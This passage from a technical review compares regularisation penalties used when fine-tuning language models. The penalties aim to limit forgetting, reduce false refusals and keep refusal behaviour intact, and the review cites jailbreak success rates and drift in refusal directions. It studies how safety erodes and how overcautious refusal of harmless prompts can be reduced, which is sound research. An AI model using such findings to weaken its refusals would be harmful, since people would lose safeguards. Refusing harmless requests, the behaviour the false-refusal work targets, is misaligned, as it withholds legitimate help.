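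Larger image models forgot less without any penalty. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Δ was −2.17 for a smaller CLIP model and −1.52 for a larger one. Results from small encoders may therefore overstate how much forgetting a penalty would prevent in a large model. Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Feature matching in generative language models

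In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first ran 1,000 randomly chosen pretraining texts through Llama-3.1-8B and stored its last-layer hidden states. They then trained the model on 15 classification and question-answering tasks in sequence, mixing these texts into the training data for each task and penalising the squared distance between the current and stored hidden states. Mixing in general text is itself a remedy, so the penalised model should be compared with one trained on the same texts without the penalty.

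MMLU fell from 66.5 to 38.3 after fine-tuning without general text, and to 50.5 when general text was included. Adding the hidden-state penalty raised the final score to 60.7, while a penalty on the output probabilities for the same texts reached only 51.0. The comparison favoured the hidden-state penalty, though, because Zhang and colleagues tried several strengths for it and only one for the output penalty.

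They also designed a looser penalty, which sorts each coordinate's original value into a low, middle or high band, with boundaries one standard deviation either side of the mean. It adds to the loss only when the new value falls outside that band. Compared with squared distance under full fine-tuning, the looser penalty gave almost the same MMLU score (60.8) and a score about two points higher on the 15 tasks.

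Wei, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Control LLM*, combine a penalty with a change to the model's structure. They copy some of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keep the originals frozen, train the copies and blend the two outputs:

h = (1 − α) · h_frozen + α · h_trained

The penalty applies to the distance between h_frozen and h_trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on 13 million mathematics examples reduced MMLU from 72.4 to 7.3. With 16 copied layers and the penalty, MMLU was 68.1, and the model scored 38.1% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 38.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

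A score of 7.3 is well below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-choice questions, so the ordinary model must often have failed to answer in the expected form. *RL's Razor* (2025) warns that this kind of formatting problem can look like lost ability in benchmark scores. The recovery to 68.1 shows that the model could still take the test properly, but not how much knowledge the ordinary model had lost.

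The table below shows the effect of the penalty in both studies by comparing, in each row, two models whose training was otherwise the same or very similar. The first four rows come from the 15-task sequence, and the last three from mathematics training with eight trainable layers.

| Training | MMLU, no penalty | MMLU, penalty | New tasks, no penalty | New tasks, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.5 | 60.7 | 39.3 | 72.6 |
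| All weights, general text in every batch | 55.6 | 57.9 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| LoRA | 58.7 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| LoRA, general text in every batch | 56.5 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Equal blend of frozen and trained layers | 58.8 | 71.7 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| Blend learned for each token | 69.1 | 66.1 | 36.7 | 35.6 |
| Trained layers without blending | 25.7 | 53.4 | 36.4 | 35.8 |

The penalty raised MMLU in six of the seven comparisons, and performance on the new tasks never fell by more than about a point. This is direct evidence that feature matching can preserve general ability in a generative model. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With full fine-tuning on the 15 tasks, the benefit shrank from 10.2 points to 2.3 when every batch contained some general text. These figures are averages over three runs, but without knowing how much the runs varied, we can't easily tell how much of that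 difference is noise.

The penalty also lowered the MMLU score by three points when the model learned its own blend. Wei and colleagues suggest that gradual blending protects the model without the penalty.

The last row comes closest to a plain anchoring penalty. Wei and colleagues label this run α = 0, which in their formula means using only the frozen layers. The run presumably used only the trained copies instead, because its score on the hard mathematics problems rose from 23.7% to 35.8%, and a model using only frozen layers could not have improved. The penalty more than doubled the model's MMLU score, to 53.4, but this was still 19 points below the original model. Blending the frozen layers back in at test time restored the original score of 72.4. Much of the method's success therefore comes from keeping the original layers in use, which makes the model larger and slower to run.

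The type of distance penalised also affected MMLU. A penalty on the angle between the two outputs, which ignores their lengths, kept the score at 71.0 at the best checkpoint, but the score had dropped to 54 by the end of training. With a penalty on squared distance, the score at the end of training was 71.6.

### Choosing what to hold in place

Anchoring a whole layer may restrict changes that do no harm. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead anchor a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. To find the heads that matter for a task, they give the model worked examples with shuffled answers, which usually makes it fail. They then replace one head's output with its average from correctly labelled examples and measure how much more probable the right answer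 becomes. They select the ten heads with the largest effect and penalise changes in their outputs during training.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned with LoRA on a series of classification tasks. Its average score on general tests, such as commonsense questions and object counting, fell from 49.9 to 45.8 without the penalty and stayed at 49.8 with it. The benefit was far larger when the prompts included five worked examples. In that setting, the average fell from 54.4 to 27.7 without the penalty and only to 53.2 with it, while performance on the newly learned tasks rose slightly.

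These gains come from two penalties used together, since Jiang and colleagues also push the model's output probabilities towards those of an earlier version. On a mixed series of tasks, however, the method lowered Mistral-7B's general average by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised that average above its starting value, so there was no loss to prevent, and the penalties apparently suppressed an improvement.

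A penalty works best when it still lets hidden states move somewhat from their original values. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) anchored reward models, which score other models' answers, to Llama-8B. A penalty strength (λ) of 0.01 kept the hidden states closest to the original but restricted learning too much. The best model used a λ of 0.0001, and its hidden states moved further, though still less than those of models trained without the penalty.

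However, a model can learn a new task without large drift. *RL's Razor* compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at similar performance on the new task. It measured similarity to the original model using a variant of CKA based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, which also caused less forgetting. The two methods differ in more than how far they move the hidden states, so this comparison doesn't show that drift caused the forgetting.

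The main results from *GeRe*, *Control LLM* and Jiang and colleagues cover knowledge, reasoning and the new tasks, but not refusals of harmful requests or false refusals of harmless ones. The effect on safety probably depends on which model supplies the original hidden states. Anchoring to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests could help preserve those refusals while the model learns mathematics. If the original model had no safety training, the penalty could slow the learning of refusals by resisting the changes that the safety data is meant to produce. Mukhoti and colleagues raise the same concern about image models, where a feature penalty can carry biases and other unwanted behaviour into the fine-tuned version.

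## Penalties on how variance is spread

Some penalties act only on the spectrum of the current hidden states, or on the angles between them, without comparing them with the pretrained model's hidden states as anchoring penalties do. Researchers disagree about whether these penalties should spread hidden states over more directions or concentrate them in fewer. The squared-cosine penalty of Liu, Chen and colleagues spreads them. I-STAR can do either, and it gave better results when it concentrated them. The formula for the Variance Concentration Loss (VCL) of Liu, Zhou and colleagues rewards concentration, although the paper's abstract describes the opposite.

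### Pushing hidden states apart

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose their penalty for models that go through several rounds of fine-tuning. In selected layers, it takes m hidden states from the answers in a batch, subtracts their mean and averages the squared cosine over all pairs:

penalty = Σ cos²(hᵢ, hⱼ) / m(m − 1), summed over all i ≠ j

total loss = task loss + β · penalty

The penalty is 0 when the centred hidden states are all perpendicular and 1 when they all lie on one line through the mean.

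CosReg, an older penalty, lacks the centring and squaring that avoid the known faults of average cosine similarity. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) tested CosReg on three language models. The penalty shifted the mean of the hidden states but left their variance as concentrated as before. Models trained with it did worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones in 20 of 27 comparisons.

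For many hidden states of equal length, the penalty is close to one divided by their participation ratio. Doubling the ratio from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.25, while doubling it from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005. The penalty mainly discourages severe concentration of variance in a few directions and has little effect on the many directions with little variance.

Cosines don't depend on vector length, so a model could satisfy the penalty while its hidden states shrink towards their mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum variance if this happens.

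A harder problem is that the penalty pushes hidden states apart even when their similarity is useful. If twenty answers in a batch begin with "I'm sorry, but", their hidden states at the same position should be similar, since the same word comes next. The penalty is also as large for opposite vectors as for identical ones, so two tight groups on either side of the mean receive almost the maximum penalty.

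A companion penalty acts on LoRA updates instead of hidden states. It penalises the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the current update and those from earlier stages, which discourages training from reusing the same directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the overlap between updates had grown from 0.32 after mathematics training to 0.51 after safety training. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare this penalty with raising the LoRA rank, because forcing an update into new directions might help only because it gives the update more usable capacity.

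They set a sensible standard for success: a penalty should reduce collapse and improve later learning while keeping most of the gain on the task being trained. But they present results for both penalties only in plots, without values, so readers can't tell how much later learning the squared-cosine penalty recovered or how much it reduced performance on the trained task.

### I-STAR: a penalty that works in either direction

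Rudman and Eickhoff call hidden states isotropic when their variance is equal in every direction, and anisotropic when it is not. In the older usage, anisotropy means a high average cosine similarity. Their measure, IsoScore*, treats the d eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as a vector, rescales it to a fixed length, measures its distance from a vector of d ones, and converts that distance into a score between 0 and 1.

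The algorithm has several steps, but they simplify to

IsoScore* = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore* is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale. The short formula gives 0.87 for an artificial distribution with 768 coordinates, close to the 0.86 that Rudman and Eickhoff report.

Their penalty, I-STAR, adds this score to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + w · (1 − IsoScore*)

A positive w spreads variance out, and a negative w concentrates it. I-STAR and the squared-cosine penalty thus control nearly the same quantity, but I-STAR uses the participation ratio and the squared-cosine penalty uses its inverse.

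A training batch usually contains too few tokens to estimate the spectrum well. For 700 samples from the artificial distribution, Chun and colleagues' small-sample approximation implies an IsoScore* of about 0.44, half the true value. I-STAR corrects for this using shrinkage. It blends the batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 hidden states and updated after each pass through the training data. On a small language-inference task, leaving out shrinkage lowered performance by 3.9% for ALBERT, 6.2% for BERT and 0.8% for DistilBERT.

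Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned these three models on nine tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and question answering. For each model and task, they tried values of w from −5 to 5 and averaged the results over five random seeds. The best value was negative in all 27 cases. With that value, the model did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 cases, tied with it in one and did worse in five.

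The gains were small, averaging about 0.35 points, with a maximum of 1.2. Some of this may come from tuning, since I-STAR was tuned over 24 combinations of strength and shrinkage, while ordinary fine-tuning had no such settings. The consistently negative sign of the best strengths is more convincing, because positive values should have been best about half the time if the sign made no difference. Even so, 19 of the 27 best settings used −1, the weakest negative value available. The results are better evidence that forcing variance to spread out hurts fine-tuning than that concentrating it helps much.

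A more important limitation for general capabilities is that Rudman and Eickhoff tested each model only on the task they had just fine-tuned it for. I-STAR could improve performance on that task while discarding information that other tasks need, and their tests would not detect the loss.

### Whether concentration does harm

Concentrating variance in a few directions might help with classification. To separate positive from negative film reviews, a model can move the two groups apart, which adds variance along the line between them. A penalty that equalises variance works against this separation. Rudman and Eickhoff cite mathematical work showing that isotropy and clustering are incompatible.

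*Shrink the longest* (2025) reports the opposite result for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on a paraphrase task that Rudman and Eickhoff also used. Anisotropy rose during ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty based on the topology of the hidden states reduced it and improved results on held-out examples, averaged over five runs. But models trained with a different version of the penalty had higher anisotropy and performed about as well as unpenalised ones. They should have performed worse if anisotropy were itself the problem, so the improvement may depend on which features of the hidden states the penalty changes, and not on anisotropy alone.

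Concentrated variance can also be part of how a pretrained model works. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) identified about 5% of the coordinates in a model's residual stream that carry unusually large values. Removing them raised perplexity from 10 to more than a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it to only 35. The large coordinates were barely useful for distinguishing correct from incorrect reasoning, however. Jha and colleagues conclude that anisotropy is a division of labour rather than a defect, with some coordinates supporting language modelling in general and others carrying more specific information.

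This seems to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. But they did this only in the last layers, where no later computation depended on those coordinates. Large values may still be essential earlier in the network.

A penalty that flattens the spectrum may be risky, because it could weaken coordinates that the model needs. Jha and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reshapes these coordinates, while reinforcement learning leaves them largely intact. A safer penalty might therefore discourage changes from the pretrained spectrum instead of rewarding an even one.

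The best amount of spread may also lie between the extremes. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Spectrum* that, with attention over long texts, models perform worse both when tokens become too alike and when they exchange too little information.

### How the Variance Concentration Loss works

Liu, Zhou and colleagues developed VCL to reduce false refusals, following their FlowLens analysis of safety data. The penalty applies to a window of neighbouring layers. The best window in their tests ran from 30% to 50% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 5 to 8 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B.

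During training, VCL collects hidden states from the window into a matrix R and centres them. A singular value decomposition of R gives the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each principal direction. The penalty is minus the share of variance in the top k directions:

VCL = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

total loss = fine-tuning loss + γ · VCL

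Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 8 and of γ from 0.5 to 100. Results were stable for k between 2 and 4, and a γ of 50 worked best.

With a weight of 50, raising the top-k share by one percentage point lowers the total loss by 0.5. Getting the same reduction from better predictions would require cutting perplexity on the training answers by 39%. VCL should therefore change the hidden states considerably, unless the share is already close to 100%.

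Before training, the leading directions may well already hold close to 100% of the variance. In the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that one direction held 99.5% of it because of massive activations. From that starting point, VCL could lower the total loss by at most 0.25. How far VCL could lower the loss in practice depends on the tokens in the matrix and on the spectrum before training, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues report neither.

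The matrix in VCL's formula appears, from its notation, to have one row per training example, so a small batch limits how evenly the measured variance can be spread. Sixteen centred rows can span at most 15 directions, so the top two must hold at least 13% of the variance, however evenly the model spreads its hidden states in general. Rudman and Eickhoff found that correcting for small batches made a clear difference to I-STAR, but the published VCL formula has no such correction.

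### A formula that contradicts the abstract

Because of its minus sign, VCL is lowest when the top k directions hold all the variance, so minimising it concentrates variance in those directions. The table shows the three penalties for the two spectra used earlier to illustrate collapse. It assumes k = 2 for VCL, w = 1 for I-STAR, and many hidden states of equal length for the squared-cosine penalty.

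| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 3, 2, 1 | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 1.53 | None (measure only) |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 0.30 | 0.66 | Discourages concentration |
| I-STAR term | 0.22 | 0.82 | Discourages concentration |
| VCL as published | −0.70 | −0.90 | Rewards concentration |

For VCL, the top two eigenvalues hold 7 of the 10 units of variance in the first spectrum and 9 in the second. The second spectrum has the lower loss, so VCL rewards the change that the other two penalties discourage.

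According to the abstract, VCL "penalizes excessive variance concentration", but according to the methods section, the loss encourages variance to concentrate along a few directions. The conference's proceedings page repeats the abstract's wording and has no correction. The published text alone does not resolve the contradiction, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues link to their source code, and the line that computes the loss would show which version they trained.

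The formula matches the explanation around it, so the minus sign may be intentional. Liu, Zhou and colleagues first considered a penalty to align the main directions of safety examples with those of general examples. They rejected it because it needs both kinds of example in each batch, and chose VCL as a simpler way to get a consistent structure. Rewarding concentration makes some sense if the problem is that the main directions rotate during training, because directions with much more variance than the rest are harder to rotate.

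However, VCL does not guarantee this stability. Eigenvalues of 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same VCL of −0.90 as 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which protects the top two directions from turning, is 3.5 in the first spectrum and 0.5 in the second. The original spectrum of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a gap of 1, so the gap can grow or shrink when VCL falls.

VCL also does not guarantee alignment. Suppose safety examples vary along one direction and general examples along a perpendicular one. With k = 2, the top two directions hold all the variance, so VCL reaches its minimum of −1 even though the two kinds of example share no direction of variation.

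In the tuning experiments, helpfulness fell when γ was too large and k was small, which weakly supports the published sign. With that sign, the penalty is most extreme when k is small, since k = 1 pulls all the variance onto a single line. With the opposite sign, the ideal is an even spread for every k, so there is less reason to expect a small k to reduce helpfulness.

The abstract's version fits the paper's diagnosis better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues blame false refusals on variance that becomes concentrated as the share of safety data grows, so rewarding concentration would seem to make the problem worse. But the experiment behind the diagnosis doesn't show whether rewarding or penalising concentration should help, because their alignment score measured how much one direction turned, not how concentrated the variance was.

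The published formula, if they did use it, puts particular pressure on the low-variance directions. Taking one unit of variance from the third direction in the spectrum 4, 3, 2, 1 lowers VCL from −0.70 to −0.78, while adding a unit to the first direction lowers it only to −0.73. GPT-2 small depended heavily on its low-variance directions in Quemy's experiments, so one might expect a strong reward for concentrating variance to damage a model's general abilities.

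### Benchmark results

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared VCL with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Tülu 3 data. They also tested a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Higher scores are better in every row of the table. DAN, HarmBench, ToxiGen and JailbreakBench test responses to harmful or toxic prompts, while OKTest, OR-Bench and XSTest test for false refusals. The last four rows test general ability, including programming (CodexEval).

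| Test | 1B, SFT | 1B, system prompt | 1B, VCL | 8B, SFT | 8B, system prompt | 8B, VCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OKTest | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| OR-Bench | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
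| XSTest | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| MMLU | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| BBH | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CodexEval | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

In the table, VCL improved the scores on both false refusals and harmful prompts, which suggests that the model became better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it had only become more likely to answer, it would have improved on false refusals but got worse on harmful prompts.

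Liu, Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract that VCL reduces false refusals by more than 35 percentage points. Scores on XSTest improved most, rising by 35 points in the smaller model and 33 in the larger one. OKTest scores rose by 23 and 21 points, and OR-Bench scores by 11 and 10. The team also used XSTest when comparing settings for VCL, so the gain on that test may be somewhat inflated. The gains on the other two tests are probably a better guide to how VCL would perform on new prompts.

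No other method in the comparison matched VCL across all the safety tests, but some came close to it or beat it on individual ones. Self-CD, which adjusts the model's token scores during generation and needs no extra training, scored 0.78 on XSTest in the smaller model and slightly beat VCL on OKTest. It scored only 0.43 on OR-Bench. Vector ablation, which removes a direction associated with false refusals, beat VCL on JailbreakBench but scored only 0.58 on XSTest.

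The general scores under VCL and ordinary fine-tuning differed by at most one point in either direction. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The paper's tables have no error bars, although its checklist says they all do.

The system prompt led to higher scores than VCL on all four general tests in the smaller model and on three of the four in the larger one. The ten-point gain it produced on CodexEval can't reflect new knowledge, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Some of the performance the fine-tuned model seemed to have lost evidently depended on how it was prompted.

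These results show that VCL did little or no harm to general ability, but they don't show that it prevented any loss, because the paper gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning. The Tülu 3 team found almost no difference in MMLU, GSM8K or BBH scores when it left out the safety data, which suggests that a penalty on safety-related distortion would have had little loss to prevent.

The baseline for the larger model is also surprisingly weak, scoring 0.56 on XSTest and 0.57 on GSM8K. The Tülu 3 team reported 90.4% and 76.2% for its own 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same dataset. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues mention a variant, XSTest-H, which could be a harder subset, and they limited answers to 512 tokens, which could have cut off some of the mathematics. But if the scores are comparable, VCL brought the model back to about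 the level that ordinary fine-tuning can reach.

The biggest omission is the share of variance in the top k directions after training. Without it, readers can't tell whether VCL concentrated the hidden states, spread them out or left them almost unchanged. Stable MMLU scores would be strong evidence that concentration is harmless if the share had risen from 30% to 90%, but hardly any evidence if it had risen from 99% to 99.5%.

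### How concentration could reduce false refusals

If VCL did concentrate the variance, it could have reduced false refusals by moving groups apart, which is also how I-STAR may help classifiers. The table gives an example with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, whose hidden states vary by 1 unit in each of 100 directions. The two groups have different centres along one of these directions, and the table shows the effect of increasing the distance between the centres from 2 to 20.

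| Measure | Centres 2 apart | Centres 20 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe for harm | 84% | 100% |
| Participation ratio | 99 | 3.9 |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| IsoScore* | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| VCL as published, k = 2 | −0.03 | −0.51 |

The wider gap removes the overlap between the groups, so a model could refuse the harmful prompts without refusing the harmless ones. The published VCL formula rewards this change, while the squared-cosine penalty and I-STAR with a positive weight penalise it. This would explain why VCL improved both kinds of safety score.

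The example does not show that this happened. VCL uses no labels, so it rewards any dominant difference in the batch, such as English versus Spanish prompts or short versus long ones. A model could lower the loss by exaggerating a difference unrelated to harm. It could also shrink all the other directions, which would make their information harder for later layers to use.

Measuring the hidden states would distinguish these possibilities. If the explanation is right, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the spread within each group, should grow under VCL. The direction joining their centres should also lie mostly within the top k directions. A rise in the top-k share without either result would suggest another cause.

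### Reversing the sign

A more direct test would be to fine-tune three copies of the same model on the same data, one with the published penalty, one with no penalty and one with the penalty's sign reversed. Researchers would need to repeat each run with several random seeds and record the top-k share and effective rank before and after training.

If only the published version of the penalty reduced false refusals, concentrating variance would be useful in this setting and the abstract's account of the problem would be wrong. This would agree with Rudman and Eickhoff's result and extend it from classifiers to a chat model. If only the reversed version reduced them, the abstract would probably be right and the formula misprinted.

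If both versions helped, that would suggest the benefit has little to do with how variance is spread. A penalty with a weight of 50 could reduce false refusals just by interfering with training, so the model learns the stock refusals less thoroughly. Training a fourth copy could test this, using a penalty of the same strength on the share of variance in a few fixed, randomly chosen directions. If that worked as well as VCL, neither concentrating variance nor spreading it out would be the cause.

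A fair comparison may need different weights for the published and reversed penalties. If the top directions start with 99% of the variance, the published version can lower the total loss by only 0.5, while the reversed version could in principle lower it by almost 50. The reversed penalty would then push hard against the largest directions, including any that the model needs for ordinary language. If the model's MMLU score collapsed, that would show that the penalty was too strong, not that spreading variance is harmful in general. Choosing weights so that one penalty raises the top-k share by as many percentage points as the other lowers it would reduce this problem, although a share that starts at 99% can rise by at most one point.

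## Penalties that protect safety-related directions

A chat model that refuses harmful requests can stop doing so after fine-tuning on harmless data such as mathematics problems. Several groups have tried to prevent this by finding the directions that carry refusal in the original model and penalising movement along those directions only. This is narrower than anchoring a whole layer, which restricts many changes unrelated to safety, or penalising the spectrum, which applies regardless of what each direction encodes. It should leave plenty of room for learning, since the hidden states of a typical 8-billion-parameter model have about 4,000 dimensions and these penalties protect between 1 and 32.

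### Computing a refusal direction

Du and colleagues compute the refusal direction separately for each layer. If μ and ν are the average hidden states of the last token over malicious and harmless prompts, the direction is the difference of these means, scaled to length 1:

r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

To track drift, they repeat the calculation at later checkpoints and take the cosine between the new direction and the original one.

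Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten passes through 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions. In the Llama models, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, but it was also strong in the layers near the output. The drift was fast in the first pass, which they attribute to the high loss at the start of training causing large changes to the weights.

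### The projection constraint

The penalty of Du and colleagues, called ProCon, keeps each hidden state at its original position along r. Before training, they record the projection r·x for every answer token at every layer. During training, they penalise any departure from it:

penalty = Σ |r·x(now) − r·x(original)|, summed over layers and answer tokens

total loss = task loss + α · penalty

The penalty does not restrict movement perpendicular to r, so it interferes little with learning, but the refusal direction can still turn. Suppose the malicious prompts average (2, 0) and the harmless ones (0, 0), so r is (1, 0). If training moves the malicious average to (2, 2) without changing any projection onto r, the penalty is zero, but the recomputed direction has turned by 45 degrees.

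A second weakness is that harmless training data contains no malicious prompts, so the penalty never acts directly on the hidden states they produce. Du and colleagues therefore added 1,000 safety examples in some runs.

They also varied the strength of the penalty over time. A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) gave limited protection, while a strong one (1 or 2) held back learning. Because drift is fastest early, they tried a strong penalty during a warm-up, followed by the usual ten passes with no penalty. The Llama models needed about four warm-up passes and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding the safety examples roughly halved the number of warm-up passes needed.

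The table shows the average attack success rate across six sets of attacks (two of plain malicious requests and four of jailbreaks) and accuracy on 500 test questions from the reasoning dataset.

| Training | Llama 2, attacks | Llama 2, task | Llama 3, attacks | Llama 3, task | Qwen2, attacks | Qwen2, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
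| No penalty | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| Strong penalty, then none | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | 66.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Safety examples and strong penalty, then none | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

The penalty did not measurably reduce performance on the trained task. With 500 questions, differences of about a point could easily be chance. A run on GSM8K gave similar results for Llama 2. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 21.8% to 32.2%, and the full method raised it to 32.0%. Attack success was 51.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.5% with the full method.

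In Llama 3, the protection depends heavily on the safety examples. Without them, more than a third of attacks succeeded despite the warm-up, and against one automated jailbreak method, PAIR, the model's answers were slightly more harmful than after ordinary fine-tuning. Du and colleagues report no run with safety examples alone for Llama 3 or Qwen2, so what the penalty adds to the examples can be measured only in Llama 2, where it cut attack success from 35.3% to 12.9%. A rival method, SWAT, which shifts more of the early training onto parts of the network that affect safety less, came close on the other two models when given the same examples, with attack success of 11.0% and 20.9%.

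ProCon reduced the drift, especially in deeper layers, and penalising every layer worked better than penalising only the last. The behaviour changed when the researchers changed the drift, which makes it more likely that drift contributes to the loss of refusals. They did not run the same penalty on a random direction, which would have shown whether the choice of direction matters. They also did not test for false refusals, which extra safety data can cause.

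### Protecting a cone of directions

A single direction may not fully describe refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) build on evidence that several directions can each produce refusals, as can mixtures of them. They describe refusal as a cone containing every combination of k perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₖ with coefficients of zero or more.

Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers and positions, a technique known as representation fine-tuning (ReFT). If B is the matrix with columns b₁ to bₖ, then P = BBᵀ projects a vector onto the space these directions span. The penalty is the squared length of the part of each edit that lies in this space:

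penalty = average of ‖P(h_edited − h)‖²

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The penalty protects the whole space, not just the cone, so it penalises an edit that strengthens refusal as much as one that weakens it. It also applies to each edit separately. An edit at an early layer that is perpendicular to the protected directions incurs no penalty, even though later layers could turn it into a change along those directions. ProCon would penalise such a change because it compares the result with the original model.

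Asif and Amiri measure drift by recomputing the directions and subtracting the average cosine of the principal angles from 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drift under unpenalised ReFT reached 0.07 after 100 steps and 0.31 after 1,000. Only 0.06 of that drift came in the last 300 steps, which agrees with the early drift Du and colleagues saw. With the penalty, drift after 1,000 steps was 0.11. The text links these measurements to training on ten harmful examples, so they are only indirect evidence about harmless data.

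Another of their measures suggests that the protected directions hold much more than refusal. It is the cosine between a hidden state and its projection onto those directions, which equals the length of the projection divided by the length of the hidden state. Before fine-tuning it was 0.91 for harmful prompts, so four directions accounted for about 83% of the squared length. Four random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would account for about 0.1%. The protected directions' share probably includes components common to all text, like the offset that inflates uncentred cosine similarity.

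The harmless fine-tuning results appear in the paper's appendix. The attack figures below are averages over three benchmarks of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Attacks, LoRA | Attacks, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 42.3% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.3% | 4.2% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA (medicine) | 35.3% | 4.6% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
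| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca (instructions) | 37.0% | 5.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard's task accuracy was 1.7 to 3.7 points lower than LoRA's. The tables give no accuracy before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of LoRA's improvement RefusalGuard prevented. If LoRA had gained only two points, even the smallest gap would mean that RefusalGuard prevented nearly all of the improvement.

The two methods in the comparison also differ in more than the penalty, since LoRA modifies weights and RefusalGuard edits hidden states. A separate experiment on Llama isolates the penalty by varying its weight, λ. Attack success fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while the utility score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9%. This is better evidence that the penalty protects refusals, but it comes from the same set of analyses as the drift measurements.

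Some of the safety figures also conflict. After GSM8K training, the penalised Llama model refused 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench, one of the three benchmarks. Yet 24% of its responses were rated at or near the top of the harmfulness scale, which is hard to explain unless the judge rated many refusals as very harmful. After LoRA, 42% of responses were rated that high. The penalty still helped by this measure, but far less than it did by attack success rate.

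### Guard models and a Fisher-weighted penalty

Hossain and colleagues tested a similar penalty on the three guard models that they fine-tuned on 2,000 harmless instructions. Their penalty, FW-SSR, runs a fixed set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the model during training and compares the hidden states with the original ones:

penalty = Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_now − h_original)‖²

U extracts 32 directions, F gives each a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. This penalty acts directly on harmful prompts, unlike when ProCon is applied to harmless data.

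The 32 directions come from a singular value decomposition of a matrix with two parts. The first part repeats the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, multiplied by five so that it dominates. The second part contains the hidden states minus their group's average, which captures differences between prompts in the same group, such as a question about fraud and one about weapons. So one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts by design, and the other 31 mostly reflect differences in content.

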